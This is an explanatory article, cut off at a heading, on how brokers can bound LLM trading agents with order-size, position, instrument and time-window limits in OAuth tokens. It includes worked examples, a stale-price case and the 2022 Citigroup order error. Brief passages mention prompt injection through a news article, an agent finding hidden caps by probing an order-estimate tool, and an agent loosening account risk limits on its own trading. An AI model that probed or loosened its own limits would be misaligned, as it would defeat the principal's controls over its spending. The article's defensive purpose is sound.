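# Order, position, instrument and time limits as authorization controls for AI trading agents

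## How an AI agent comes to place a share order

An AI trading agent is a program, built around a large language model, that takes in market information and sends orders to buy or sell on someone's behalf. The person or firm whose money it trades is called the principal. Banks and funds were running programs that sent orders by fixed rules decades before language models existed. With an agent, the principal can instead state a goal in ordinary language, and the model selects which shares to buy, how many, and when.

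*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies in this field and divides a trading agent into four components. Perception takes in prices, news and charts. Memory keeps earlier observations and results, reasoning produces a candidate decision, and execution turns that decision into an order, whose outcome feeds the next round. Eighty of the studies evaluate systems that produce tradable actions, with those actions feeding back into the test, presumably on past or simulated prices in most cases. Only 47 of the 80 report how they handle execution. The research is therefore a better guide to how agents pick trades than to what happens to a real order after the agent sends it, which is when limits on the agent's authority apply.

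### Orders and positions

A private investor trades on an exchange through a broker, a firm licensed to handle other people's trades. The broker holds the account and passes the investor's orders to the exchange.

The two basic kinds of order differ in what they fix. A market order is an instruction to buy or sell at once, at whatever price the market offers. A limit order names the worst price that the principal will accept: a limit order to buy at $50 can execute at $50 or $49.90 but never at $50.10. The price of that protection is that the order may not execute at all. (The "limit" in a limit order is a condition on price and has nothing to do with limits on the agent's authority, although the two can meet in one order.)

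An order can take a long time to complete. Say an agent sends a limit order to buy 80 shares at $50 while the shares trade at $50.40. The order stays at the exchange. Later the price dips and the agent buys 30 shares, leaving 50 still on order. A working order is one that the exchange has accepted but not fully executed, and that nobody has cancelled. Working orders are easy to overlook because the shares they may still buy do not appear among the account's holdings.

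A position is what the account holds in one share or fund. A long position is shares the principal owns, and it gains when the price rises. In a short position, someone borrows shares, sells them, and must buy them back later to return them. This gains when the price falls, but the potential loss is unlimited because the price can rise without limit. The notional value of an order or a position is its price multiplied by its quantity, so 80 shares at $50 have a notional value of $4,000.

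### From instruction to execution

Suppose a share called AAA trades at $50.40 and the principal writes to the agent, "Put about $4,000 into AAA, but pay no more than $50 a share." The agent's software passes this message to the model with a list of tools. A tool is a function that an outside service runs on request, such as looking up a price or placing an order. The model produces only text, so it cannot run the tools itself. When its text includes a tool call (the name of a tool and the values to fill in), the software sends the call to the service and returns the result to the model as text.

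Agents and services need a common format for this exchange, and a widely used one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes it as an open standard that lets agents use external services and act for a user. The service runs an MCP server, which publishes each tool's name, written description and expected inputs. Any agent that supports MCP can then use the tools without custom programming for that service.

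For example, the US online broker Robinhood lists ten tools in *Trading with your agent*. For the AAA instruction, an agent might first call `get_portfolio` for the account's value and the money available for purchases, and then `get_equity_quotes` for the current price. It might then call `review_equity_order`, which simulates the order and returns any warnings, and finally `place_equity_order`. The review is a separate tool, so it appears that an agent can skip it. Only the tools that place and cancel orders change anything in the account; the other eight look things up or simulate. One of the lookups covers all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, so an agent may see much more than it can trade with. In this version, agents could place only long orders for shares and could not take short positions.

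Each call must also carry proof that the caller may act on the account. One common form is an API key, a long secret string that works much like a password for software. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) Anyone who obtains a copy of the key can generally use it until the customer or the service revokes it.

OAuth, a standard for delegated access, uses a different procedure. The principal logs in at the broker, sees which program is requesting access and to what, and approves the request. The broker then issues the program an access token, usually with an expiry time, and the program never learns the principal's password. For the purpose of trading limits, keys and OAuth tokens are both authorization tokens, because with each request the agent presents one, which contains or refers to the agent's permissions.

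When the call arrives, the broker uses the token to identify the account and turns the call into an order to buy 80 shares of AAA with a limit price of $50. The broker runs its own checks, some of which the US Market Access Rule requires, and sends the order to an exchange or to another firm that fills customers' orders. The order waits there as a working order until sellers accept $50. The broker receives a report of each execution and updates the account. The agent receives this information when it next requests the status of its orders.

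After the principal's first instruction, the rest of this chain may run without a person. Robinhood warns customers that an agent instructed to act without approval can place trades that nobody has confirmed. The model may make mistakes, such as reading "$5,000" as 5,000 shares, matching a company's name to the wrong ticker symbol, or using a price that is ten minutes old. In each case the order is well formed, and the exchange cannot distinguish it from one the principal wanted.

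A principal could try to prevent this by adding a line to the instruction, such as "never spend more than $5,000 at once". That probably makes an oversized order less likely, but the line is only more text in the model's input, and no other part of the chain checks the order against it. A bound is a limit that the principal declares before the agent trades, in a form that a machine can check. It needs an enforcement point, a component that compares each request with the bound and can refuse the request. The enforcement point has to be between the model's output and the exchange, because a faulty order starts with that output.

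### How far agents have come into use

Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents on May 27, 2026. The service launched as a beta, for shares only at first, and customers connect an agent of their choice through MCP and fund a dedicated account for it (Robinhood, 2026). Robinhood suggested uses ranging from rebalancing a long-term portfolio to automatically buying "oversold" stocks and selling them when they return to their average price.

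The disclosures beneath the announcement leave the risk with the customer. Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents. It also cautions that agents can misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information, and that their strategies may be hard to stop in real time. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, lists AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 supervisory report. According to The Decoder's summary, FINRA is concerned that agents could act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, make decisions that are difficult to follow, or leak sensitive data. Limits on orders are relevant to the first two concerns, but they do not make decisions easier to follow or prevent leaks.

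On September 29, 2026, Robinhood introduced its own agents, which customers set up inside the app without connecting anything. Robinhood (2026) said that these agents would ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer switched that setting off. It also announced an upcoming feature called Loops, which turns a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, overnight if the customer wishes. With a Loop, the agent may place an order weeks after the principal gave the one-sentence instruction that caused it.

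*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, Fortune, 2026) described a demonstration in which a user named an agent, chose among two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and could then give instructions as plain as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood announced only that the agents were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. The agents were live by the company's earnings call of October 27, according to *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese translation of the call.

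The adoption figures all come from Robinhood. Roberts reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. But Robinhood claimed that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, and tool use includes looking up prices.

The second number is also far too large to be a count of trades. In October 2025, Robinhood (2025) recorded an average of 3.1 million equity trades a day across all its customers, or about 5.1 million including options and crypto. On the October 2026 call, in 金融界's translation, the finance chief said share and options volumes had grown by around 50 percent over the past year, which is far too little to close the gap. The number is ordinary as a count of tool calls. Across 150,000 accounts, it averages some 200 calls per account each day, about what an agent would make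 by checking one price every two minutes through a six-and-a-half-hour trading session.

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on the October call that customers held more than $250 million in accounts for agents. He pointed out that these accounts start empty, so customers must have chosen to move the money in. The translation contains errors in other numbers, so this figure is best treated as approximate. Robinhood (2026) reported 28.7 million funded customers and $396 billion in assets on its platform at the end of September, so about half a percent of customers had accounts for agents, and those accounts held well under a tenth of a percent of the assets. The average is roughly $1,700 an account, or less if many more customers have opened one since September. None of these figures measures how many orders agents placed.

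Roberts writes that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect an agent through MCP tools. According to him, liability for an agent's mistakes is unsettled. Robinhood maintains that hosting agents is not giving financial advice, and the law is still developing. Customers who may be unable to recover a loss have good reason to limit it in advance. Roberts mentions that Robinhood's new service lets users cap how much the agent trades at a time, among other safeguards.

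### A token with four limits

An invented example, modelled on no particular broker's product, shows what a fuller set of limits looks like. A principal gives an agent an authorization token with these bounds:

| Bound | Setting in the example |
|---|---|
| Single-order cap | $5,000 for any one order |
| Position cap | $25,000 for everything the agent holds |
| Permitted and prohibited lists | May trade stocks AAA and BBB and one exchange-traded fund; may not trade stock CCC |
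| Trading window | 10:00 to 15:30, New York time |

An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of assets, often the shares of many companies, and its own shares trade on an exchange like a stock. The trading window excludes the first and last half hour of the regular US session, which runs from 9:30 to 16:00. If the account starts with no shares, five purchases of the largest permitted size bring the agent to its position cap. The earlier order for 80 shares of AAA at $50, sent at 11:00, satisfies all four limits if the agent does not already hold more than $21,000 in shares.

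Each limit can catch a different kind of accident. An agent that mistakes $5,000 for 5,000 shares would order $250,000 worth of AAA at $50, fifty times the single-order cap. An agent that fails to register its own purchases and repeats a $4,000 order every ten minutes would spend $24,000 in an hour without any order exceeding that cap. An agent that confuses ticker symbols could buy CCC by mistake. A Loop that the principal forgot to switch off might trade at three in the morning, when few other people are trading and prices can be poor.

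Whether the limits catch these accidents depends on details that the table leaves out, such as which price the broker uses to value an order, whether working orders count toward the position cap, and who checks the limits. An agent can also cause losses while complying with every limit in the table. Each of the four limits therefore has to be assessed for which harms it stops and which it lets through.

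## How a token states trading limits

The simplest permission in OAuth is a scope, a short label such as `orders:write` that a program requests and the principal approves. A broker that receives a token with this scope can tell that the agent may place orders, but not how large they may be, in which shares, or at what hours. The broker could define longer labels, such as `orders:write:AAA:max5000`, but it would need one for every combination of stock and amount, and the principal would see a long list of them on the consent screen.

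*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) describes the same problem for payments. A scope is enough to request read access to someone's profile, but it cannot express permission to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant. RFC 9396 adds a field called `authorization_details`, which holds a list of objects in JSON, a text format for named values. It is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the Internet.

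Every object in the list needs a `type`, which determines what other fields the object may have and what they mean. RFC 9396 does not define a type for share trading, so a broker has to write its own. The meaning the broker gives each field matters because the same kind of number can set different limits. In the standard's payment example, the amount of 123.50 euros is the exact sum of a single transfer. In a trading token, an amount could be the exact size of an order, the largest size of any order, or the total for all orders together.

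The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues requires the authorization server (the component that issues tokens) to refuse requests with unknown types, unknown fields, invalid values or missing required fields. Without this rule, a server might ignore a single-order cap misspelled as `max_ordr` and issue a token with no cap. The rule catches a missing cap only if the broker's type makes the cap a required field, because a request that leaves out an optional field is still valid.

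Combining objects can also raise a limit unintentionally. One object grants every combination of the values it lists, and several objects together grant the union of their rights. A principal who wants a $5,000 order cap for stocks and a $2,000 order cap for the fund might write two objects and repeat the $25,000 position cap in each. The agent could then build up $50,000 in positions, unless the type defines the position cap as shared across the objects.

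*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) proposes tokens that identify an AI agent, its task and its capabilities. A capability is an action with constraints on it. The standard constraints include limits on requests per minute, hour or day, and on web domains, data sizes, regions and times, but none on amounts of money, order sizes or positions. An hourly limit on requests comes closest to a trading limit, since it would bound the number of orders, though not their size. Cruz allows industry groups to add their own constraints, and a broker could add the missing caps that way.

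Cruz's profile is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Individuals can submit such drafts to the IETF, which treats them as work in progress, and each version is valid for at most six months. This is the first version, written by a single independent author, and its listed expiry date is August 6, 2026.

### The example written as a token

None of these documents defines a format for all four limits in the running example, so the token below is invented. Its structure follows RFC 9396, and its holder proof follows Cruz. The amounts use a notation from *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft. `ETF1` is the exchange-traded fund.

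```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.broker.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.broker.example",
  "sub": "agent-07",
  "jti": "token-3812",
  "exp": 1795208400,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-agent-key" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "https://broker.example/share-trading",
      "identifier": "account-5520",
      "actions": ["buy", "sell"],
      "instruments": {
        "permitted": ["AAA", "BBB", "ETF1"],
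        "prohibited": ["CCC"]
      },
      "max_order": { "amount": 500000, "unit": "USD", "scale": 2 },
      "max_position": { "amount": 2500000, "unit": "USD", "scale": 2 },
      "window": { "from": "10:00", "to": "15:30",
                  "zone": "America/New_York" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The broker would issue this as a JSON Web Token (JWT), which contains the text above in encoded form and a digital signature. Anyone who holds an ordinary signed JWT can read it, but changing a single character invalidates the signature. The agent can therefore see its $5,000 cap but cannot raise it.

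`iss` (issuer) identifies the server that signed the token. `aud` (audience) identifies the service the token is for, which prevents the agent from using a trading token at, say, the broker's payments service. `sub` identifies the agent, and `jti` is the token's serial number.

`exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 16:00 in New York on Friday, November 20, 2026. Cruz recommends much shorter lifetimes, with five minutes for high-risk actions that change data and fifteen minutes at most. The server would then have to keep issuing new tokens with the same limits, and anything counted per token, such as requests under Cruz's limits, would restart from zero each time. Read literally, a limit of 50 requests an hour would allow 600 if the agent received a new token every five minutes. The broker has to count holdings per account, or a new token would also reset the position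 cap.

The `cnf` field contains the holder proof, a fingerprint of the agent's cryptographic key. The agent keeps the private half of the key and uses it to sign a short proof with each request. A thief who copies the token from a log file cannot produce that proof. Without this field, the token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Cruz considers bearer tokens insufficient for high-risk actions. The proof does not protect against an attacker who manipulates the agent, because the agent still holds its key.

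The `identifier` field specifies the account. The agent's software may not know the account number when it requests access, but RFC 9396 allows the principal to select an account on the consent screen, and the server then adds it to the token. The `actions` field permits only buying and selling, so the token does not authorize withdrawing money or selling short. Spelling and capitalization in the instrument lists must be exact because RFC 9396 requires text to be compared character by character, so `aaa` does not match `AAA`.

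Each cap has an amount, a unit and a scale. A scale of 2 means that the last two digits are cents, so 500000 is $5,000.00. Schrock forbids software to guess the scale. A wrong guess of 0 would turn the same digits into $500,000. Schrock's field holds a budget that the agent uses up by spending. The position cap uses the same notation but works differently, since selling shares makes room under it again.

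`window` repeats every day until the token expires. Cruz's time window has one start time and one end time, each with a date, so a single entry could cover one trading day but not a week of them.

### Deciding on an order

Suppose that the agent presents this token at 11:00 on Monday, November 16, with an order to buy 80 shares of AAA at no more than $50. The account already holds $18,000 in shares and has a working order to buy another $2,000. The broker can decide as follows:

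1. Verify the signature, the audience, the expiry time and the holder proof. The broker uses a key that it already trusts for this issuer, never one that arrives with the token.
2. Match the action, the account and the time. The token permits buying in account 5520, and 11:00 is inside the window.
3. Match the instrument. AAA is on the permitted list and not on the prohibited one.
4. Compute the size of the order. 80 × $50 = $4,000, which is below $5,000.
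5. Compute the exposure that would result. $18,000 + $2,000 + $4,000 = $24,000, which is below $25,000.
6. Accept the order only if every comparison has produced a definite yes. If a value is missing or a comparison is undecided, refuse.

Schrock stresses that the first step, verification, establishes only that the token is genuine, not that the order is within the token's scope or that any budget remains. His draft also requires the enforcement point to work out the proposed action itself instead of relying on the requester's labels. If the agent orders 800 shares and attaches a note that the order is worth $4,000, the fourth step must still calculate its value as $40,000.

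The last rule applies at every step. A market order has no set price, so the broker cannot determine the order's size without a rule for choosing a price. Nor can the broker compare an order in Canadian dollars with a cap in US dollars unless the type defines a conversion. If the holdings database is down, the broker cannot complete the fifth step and refuses the order, even though it was probably harmless. Without exceptions, the rule would also block risk-reducing sales during an outage, when the principal may most want to sell.

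The first four steps need little beyond the token, the order, a clock and perhaps a market price. The fifth also needs the state of the account, because a signature cannot show how much of a cap the agent has already used. Schrock calls a signed grant without a durable record of spending "replayable budget metadata". Every design therefore needs the broker to keep some record of usage, but it remains open whether the broker should also store the caps.

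### Limits stored at the broker

NinjaTrader's *Authentication & Access* describes a design that stores them there. NinjaTrader is a US futures broker whose MCP server for agents is in beta, with one version for simulated money and one for real money. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and customers trade in whole contracts.

When a customer connects an agent, the usual OAuth login leads to a consent screen with three groups of settings. The first lists actions the agent may take, such as placing orders or managing price alerts. The second covers what it may read, from market prices to account balances. The third sets risk limits, which only cap the trading that the first group allows. The agent's software then receives a token whose connection scope is `mcp:connect`.

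All four risk limits are optional, and NinjaTrader leaves them off by default:

- Maximum total exposure caps the worst-case open position across all products, including working orders.
- Maximum traded volume caps the contracts traded in one exchange session. Buying two contracts and selling them again uses up four.
- Per-product limits apply the same two caps to a single product.
- Per-contract limits apply them to a single contract.

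Listing any product or contract also creates a permitted list, because the agent can then open positions only in what the customer has listed. The server stores the limits with the connection and checks them whenever the agent sends an order that opens a position, but it always allows orders that close one. The limits include no cap on a single order and no trading window, and they count contracts instead of dollars, so a customer could reproduce only part of the running example with them.

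NinjaTrader's account-level risk settings also apply, and the agent must stay within the stricter limit. If the account allows ten contracts and the connection allows four, the agent can hold four. If the customer raises the connection's limit to twenty, the agent can hold only ten. One permission on the consent screen lets an agent modify the account-level settings, so an agent granted both this and trading permission can loosen the account's limits on its own trading. The agent appears unable to change the connection's limits, since customers edit them on a separate settings page.

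When the broker stores a risk limit, a customer's change to it takes effect on the agent's next tool call. A change to the agent's permissions takes effect only when the software refreshes its access token, which is valid for about 80 minutes. A limit written into a signed token would have a similar delay, unless the broker also kept a list of revoked tokens.

No tool returns the connection's limits, so the agent learns of a limit only when the server rejects an order, with an error that includes the limit's name and the current value. An agent that plans to buy six contracts in three orders of two may discover a cap of five only at the third order, after buying four. If the missing contracts were meant to offset the risk of the others, the customer is worse off than with no trade.

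NinjaTrader gives no reason for hiding the limits. Its `estimate_order` tool reports whether an order would exceed a limit without placing it, so an agent could find a cap by checking larger and larger orders. Cruz instead puts the constraints in the token, where the agent can presumably read them, but the server's error messages must not reveal which constraint an order violated. A readable token seems better for an agent that is trying to comply, because the agent can plan around its caps from the start.

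A third design puts only a reference in the token. In *Agent Operation Authorization*, an individual Internet-Draft (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), the token contains the identifier of a policy that the authorization server has registered. The agent drafts this policy from the user's instruction. In the draft's example, a user asks for "something cheap" to go in a shopping cart, and the agent proposes a rule that permits amounts up to 50. The server shows the user a sentence about items under $50, records the user's approval with the time and the exact wording, and signs the record.

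The signed record would be useful in a dispute over what a principal agreed to. But here the agent proposes its own limits, so the protection depends on the principal reading the screen carefully. It also depends on the sentence on the screen matching the rule. In the example, the sentence has a dollar sign, but the rule is a line of code that compares an amount with 50.0 and doesn't specify a currency.

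RFC 9396 lets the authorization server write authorization details, such as trading caps, into a JWT. Alternatively, the service that receives the token can request them from the authorization server, a procedure called introspection. Carrying the caps in the token is convenient when several services must check the same token and do not share a database. With one broker, that advantage is small, and storing the caps beside the running totals is simpler and lets the principal tighten a limit immediately.

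### Fields for a trading agent

A broker also has to decide which limits to offer. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) defines a vocabulary for trading, the Trading Governance Profile, which a principal can use to express an agent's authority. Its terms include maximum order value, maximum exposure, permitted instruments, permission to borrow, the level of autonomy, and the cases in which a person must approve. The profile supplies these terms but does not itself grant any authority.

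The principal fills in the ceiling, the most that the agent may ever do. Shajari's system then derives the agent's effective authority, which can never exceed the ceiling but can shrink when conditions change, for example when the market becomes more volatile than in the agent's tests. One component of this authority holds "value or risk limits", which can depend on other components. The maximum order value might therefore be lower for a thinly traded share or for an agent that acts without approval.

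Such a scheme should also limit losses and the number of orders, because caps on order value and exposure don't restrict either. An agent that buys and sells $4,000 of AAA thirty times a day never exceeds the caps in the running example if it starts with no shares. A limit of ten orders a day would stop it early. A daily loss limit would stop it only after the principal had lost that much in trading costs. A loss limit also needs a definition of loss, because the broker may or may not count falls in the value of shares the agent still holds.

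Shajari also separates the agent's authority from what the account can support. A broker may offer a customer a large loan while the principal prohibits the agent from borrowing. Conversely, an agent authorized to place a $10,000 order cannot do so if the account has only $3,000 to spend. In the running example, depositing $100,000 would not change the $25,000 position cap.

An authorization system can do more than accept or refuse an order. In one example, an agent with a limit of $10,000 per order proposes an order for $8,000, but a required compliance clearance has not arrived. The system can hold the order until the clearance comes through. It can also escalate an order to a person. The order does not proceed in the meantime in either case, so both outcomes are compatible with refusing whatever is undecided.

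The running example fits the three vocabularies to very different degrees:

| Bound in the example | Cruz's standard constraints | NinjaTrader's connection limits | Shajari's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per order | None | None | Maximum order value |
| $25,000 in total | None | Maximum total exposure, in contracts | Maximum exposure |
| Permitted instruments | None | Listed products or contracts | Permitted trading instruments |
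| 10:00 to 15:30 each day | A start and an end, each with a date | None | A general component for operating constraints |

Shajari's is the closest match, but it is a research proposal by an independent researcher, who tested a prototype with a simulated broker.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

An agent may hand part of its work to another program. For example, the main agent might choose the stocks and leave a sub-agent to place the orders for AAA. If the main agent passed on its own token, the sub-agent would receive all of the main agent's authority. To avoid this, the main agent can use an OAuth procedure called token exchange, in which it presents its token to the authorization server and obtains one with less authority for the sub-agent.

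In Cruz's example, a research agent that can search the web and draft articles delegates to a tool that collects web pages. The tool's token permits only searching, on one website instead of the agent's two, at 50 requests an hour instead of 100, and for half an hour instead of an hour. The token also records the chain of delegation and the serial number of its parent token. A maximum depth limits how many times the authority can pass from one program to the next.

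To enforce the rule that delegation may only narrow authority, the server needs a definition of "narrower". Shajari supplies one. For two sets of limits A and B, he writes A ⪯ B if A is no more permissive than B in any dimension. It follows that every order that satisfies A also satisfies B. For the running example, the comparison could go like this:

| Field | Main agent | Acceptable for a sub-agent | Too broad |
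|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | AAA, BBB, ETF1 | AAA | AAA, DDD |
| Single-order cap | $5,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Position cap | $25,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Trading window | 10:00 to 15:30 | 10:00 to 12:00 | 9:45 to 12:00 |
| Expiry | Friday, 16:00 | Monday, 16:00 | The following week |

A single value from the last column is enough to reject the whole request. A sub-agent with a $2,000 order cap and a $40,000 position cap has less authority than the main agent in one respect and more in another, so neither set of limits contains the other. Cruz requires at least one reduction in every derived token. This request meets that condition but fails his separate requirement that a derived token must not contain broader capabilities than the original.

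Software can make this comparison only if it is programmed with the meaning of each field. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to tell whether one set of authorization details requests more than another, and they warn against simply comparing the objects. For example, deleting CCC from the prohibited list shortens the token but may give the agent more authority. An empty permitted list is worse, because one programmer may take it to mean no instruments and another may take it to mean all of them.

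Schrock's draft requires a check of every link in the chain back to the original grant. The child's amount must not exceed what the parent delegated, its unit and scale must stay the same, and its period of validity must lie within the parent's. Each grant must also specify what happens to its descendants if the principal revokes it. With "cascade", every descendant loses the power to start new actions, whereas with "direct", a sub-agent keeps authority it has already received. Cascade is the safer setting for a principal who wants to stop an agent quickly.

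Narrowing each sub-agent's token does not limit what several sub-agents can hold together. If the broker counts their holdings separately, two sub-agents with position caps of $20,000 each can build up $40,000 between them, even though each has less authority than the main agent. Schrock treats delegation as a transfer, so the main agent can no longer spend what it has given to a sub-agent. This requires a shared record of the budget. NinjaTrader measures each connection's limits against the positions and working orders of the entire account, so opening another connection does not provide an additional allowance.

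## Capping the size of a single order

Under a single-order cap, an order passes if its quantity times a reference price does not exceed the cap. In the running example, the order for 80 shares of AAA at $50 passes, but one for 101 shares, worth $5,050, does not. This is a per-action check, meaning it evaluates each order without considering any others.

Most of the ways in which the check can fail come from the choice of price.

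### Shares or dollars

A cap in shares avoids this problem because it needs no price. The US stock exchange MIAX Pearl Equities applies a share cap to every member's orders (MIAX, 2025). The cap is 25,000 shares unless the member chooses another figure, up to a million. A cap in dollars is optional and has no default. Exchanges offer these checks to brokers, but a broker can apply the same checks to an agent's orders.

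The drawback of a cap set in shares is that 100 shares are worth $5,000 at $50 each and $50,000 at $500 each. If a company with $50 shares merged every ten into one, the new shares would trade near $500, and the same cap would allow about ten times as much money.

A dollar cap treats all stocks alike but depends on a correct price, so it can be combined with a share cap. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, the documentation of a research platform that connects language-model agents to Robinhood accounts, describes a default cap of $25 per order and a cap of 10,000 shares. These are so far apart that the share cap is stricter only for stocks priced below a quarter of a cent. Caps of $5,000 and 150 shares for AAA would be closer together. Even if the broker's price were completely wrong, no order could exceed 150 shares, or $7,500 at $50 a share.

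### Which price to use

The broker can value an order at the price of the last trade, the current quote or the order's own limit price. The last trade may have been hours ago if few people trade the stock. A quote consists of the best bid (the highest price any buyer currently offers) and the best offer (the lowest price any seller will currently accept).

MIAX values a limit order at its limit price. It values a market order at the opposite side of the quote, which is the best offer for a purchase and the best bid for a sale. Before fees, a limit order to buy can cost no more than its value at the limit price.

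The limit price on a sell order is the lowest acceptable price, so the order may be worth far more than its value at that price. Suppose the agent holds 490 shares of AAA, worth $24,500 at $50 each, and places an order to sell them all with a limit of $1. Valued at the limit price, the order is worth $490 and easily passes the size check. Valuing sell orders at the higher of the limit price and the best bid would close this gap.

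The principal also has to decide whether to cap sales as well as purchases. FinAgent Orchestration caps both. This prevents an agent from mistakenly selling the whole holding in one order, but an agent with good reason to sell those 490 shares needs five orders.

A market order to buy can cost more than the check calculates, because the best offer may cover only part of it. If the agent orders 99 shares when the best offer is $50, the check values the order at $4,950. But if only 40 shares are available at $50 and the rest cost $51, the principal pays $5,009. The excess is small here but can be large in a thinly traded stock. A broker could add a safety margin to the quote or refuse market orders.

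When there is no quote, FinAgent Orchestration's software rejects the order, in line with the rule that an order is refused if the comparison can't be decided. MIAX rejects market orders without a quote only if the member has asked it to. Cboe (2026), another US exchange operator, offers running totals of members' open orders. It excludes unexecuted market orders from these totals because such orders have no price on entry, so they effectively count as zero until they execute.

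### How a stale price defeats the cap

Suppose AAA closes at $40 on Monday. The company reports good results overnight, and at 10:05 on Tuesday the best offer is $52. The broker's price feed has failed, so the check uses Monday's close. The agent sends a market order to buy 120 shares.

| | Price | Value of 120 shares | Result against the $5,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the broker's check | $40 | $4,800 | Passes |
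| In the market | $52 | $6,240 | Should fail |

The order goes through, and the principal spends at least $1,240 more than the cap allows. If the true price is *r* times the stale one, an order worth up to *r* times the cap can pass. Here *r* is 1.3, so the agent could have bought 125 shares for $6,500. When the stale price is too high, the broker refuses orders that the cap permits, which is usually less harmful.

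A limit price would have prevented the overspending. With a limit of $41, the order would have passed the check at $4,920 and then waited, because nobody was selling at $41.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its 2026 supervisory report, recommends having substitute data, such as the last sale price or the previous day's closing price, for when no current quote is available. A substitute keeps the check running, but it caused the error in this example. The broker could record the age of every price and accept an old one only for limit orders, or only with a wide safety margin.

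If the agent's quote tool and the broker's check use the same price feed, an error in the feed affects both. The agent may have chosen 120 shares because it also calculated $4,800, and the check would then repeat that mistake.

### Amendments and rounding

If size caps applied only to new orders, an agent could order 80 shares and then amend the working order to 800. MIAX therefore applies its share and dollar caps to amendments as well. Price changes also need checking, because raising the limit on 80 shares from $50 to $65 increases the order's value from $4,000 to $5,200.

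When an agent adds to a partly executed order, the broker has to count the executed shares toward the cap, or the order could keep growing through repeated amendments. If the agent has bought 30 shares of an 80-share order and adds 30 more, the 80 shares still to buy are worth $4,000, but the whole order is for 110 shares worth $5,500.

Lowering the cap may not affect orders that are already waiting. Cboe's futures exchange applies a new size limit to these orders only when someone modifies them or the system processes them again.

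Rounding can also push an order over the cap. At $50.20 a share, $5,000 buys 99.6 shares, and rounding to the nearest whole share gives 100, which cost $5,020. FinAgent Orchestration's software always rounds down. It also shrinks an oversized order to fit the cap, whereas MIAX rejects it. Shrinking is convenient when an agent overshoots by a few dollars, but worse than rejecting when the mistake is serious. An agent that meant to buy 5 shares of AAA but ordered 5,000 would get 99, about twenty times what it intended, whereas it would get none if the order were rejected.

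### Which mistakes the cap stops

The cap is good at stopping orders that are mistakenly many times too large. It works whether the model misread the principal's message or followed an instruction an attacker hid in a news article, because the cap is applied only to the resulting order.

Whether a cap on order size catches a mistake depends on how large the order was meant to be. An extra zero multiplies an order by ten, so a $5,000 cap catches it only if the agent meant to spend more than $500. A $300 order that becomes $3,000 passes and looks normal to the broker. Reading cents as dollars multiplies the amount by a hundred, so the cap catches this mistake when the intended amount is above $50. Mistaking a dollar amount for a number of shares multiplies the order by the share price. If AAA trades at $50, the cap catches that mistake when the intended amount is above $100.

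### The Citigroup order of May 2, 2022

A professional trader made the same kind of mistake at Citigroup's London trading firm, which had several size limits. Two UK regulators later fined the firm about £62 million in total, partly over this incident. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, each describe what happened in a *Final Notice* (2024).

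The trader wanted to sell a basket of European stocks worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the dollar value and another for the number of units of a stock index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked only one field, which normally showed the basket's value. The field's data feed was down, so the software replaced the missing index price with −1. The field then showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see for a sale. A cap that used the same price would not have stopped the order, because a negative value is below any cap. An enforcement point should treat a price of zero or less as missing.

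The system then displayed 711 warnings in one window, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. A trader can override soft blocks, which made up most of the warnings, but not the 65 hard blocks that the Prudential Regulation Authority counts. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" and then confirmed a total of about $196 billion in a second window.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
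| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks on the order screen | 58 | $248 billion |
| Blocked on entry to the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent for gradual sale over the day | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |

The trader noticed and cancelled the rest of the order 14 minutes after placing it, but by then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the sales coincided with a brief fall of just over 4 percent in an index of European stocks.

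The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but their limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares applied to each stock separately. The mistake had multiplied every order by about 7,700. An intended sale of less than about $260,000 therefore stayed under the $2 billion limit, and the average intended sale was about $166,000.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, and according to the FCA, such a block would have prevented the whole incident. London's soft block on baskets above $100 million was triggered, but the warning stated only that the total could not be found because market data was missing.

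A warning is even weaker protection against an AI agent, which may place an order despite warnings from a tool such as Robinhood's order review. A soft block is useful only if someone other than the agent decides whether to release the order. FINRA recommends written procedures for these decisions, a recorded reason for each release and a separate review of those reasons. Citigroup's own auditors reported in 2020 that nobody was monitoring overrides in part of its European share-trading business. For the example token, the principal could require personal approval for orders above $2,000 and keep $5,000 as the hard limit.

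### Setting the level of the cap

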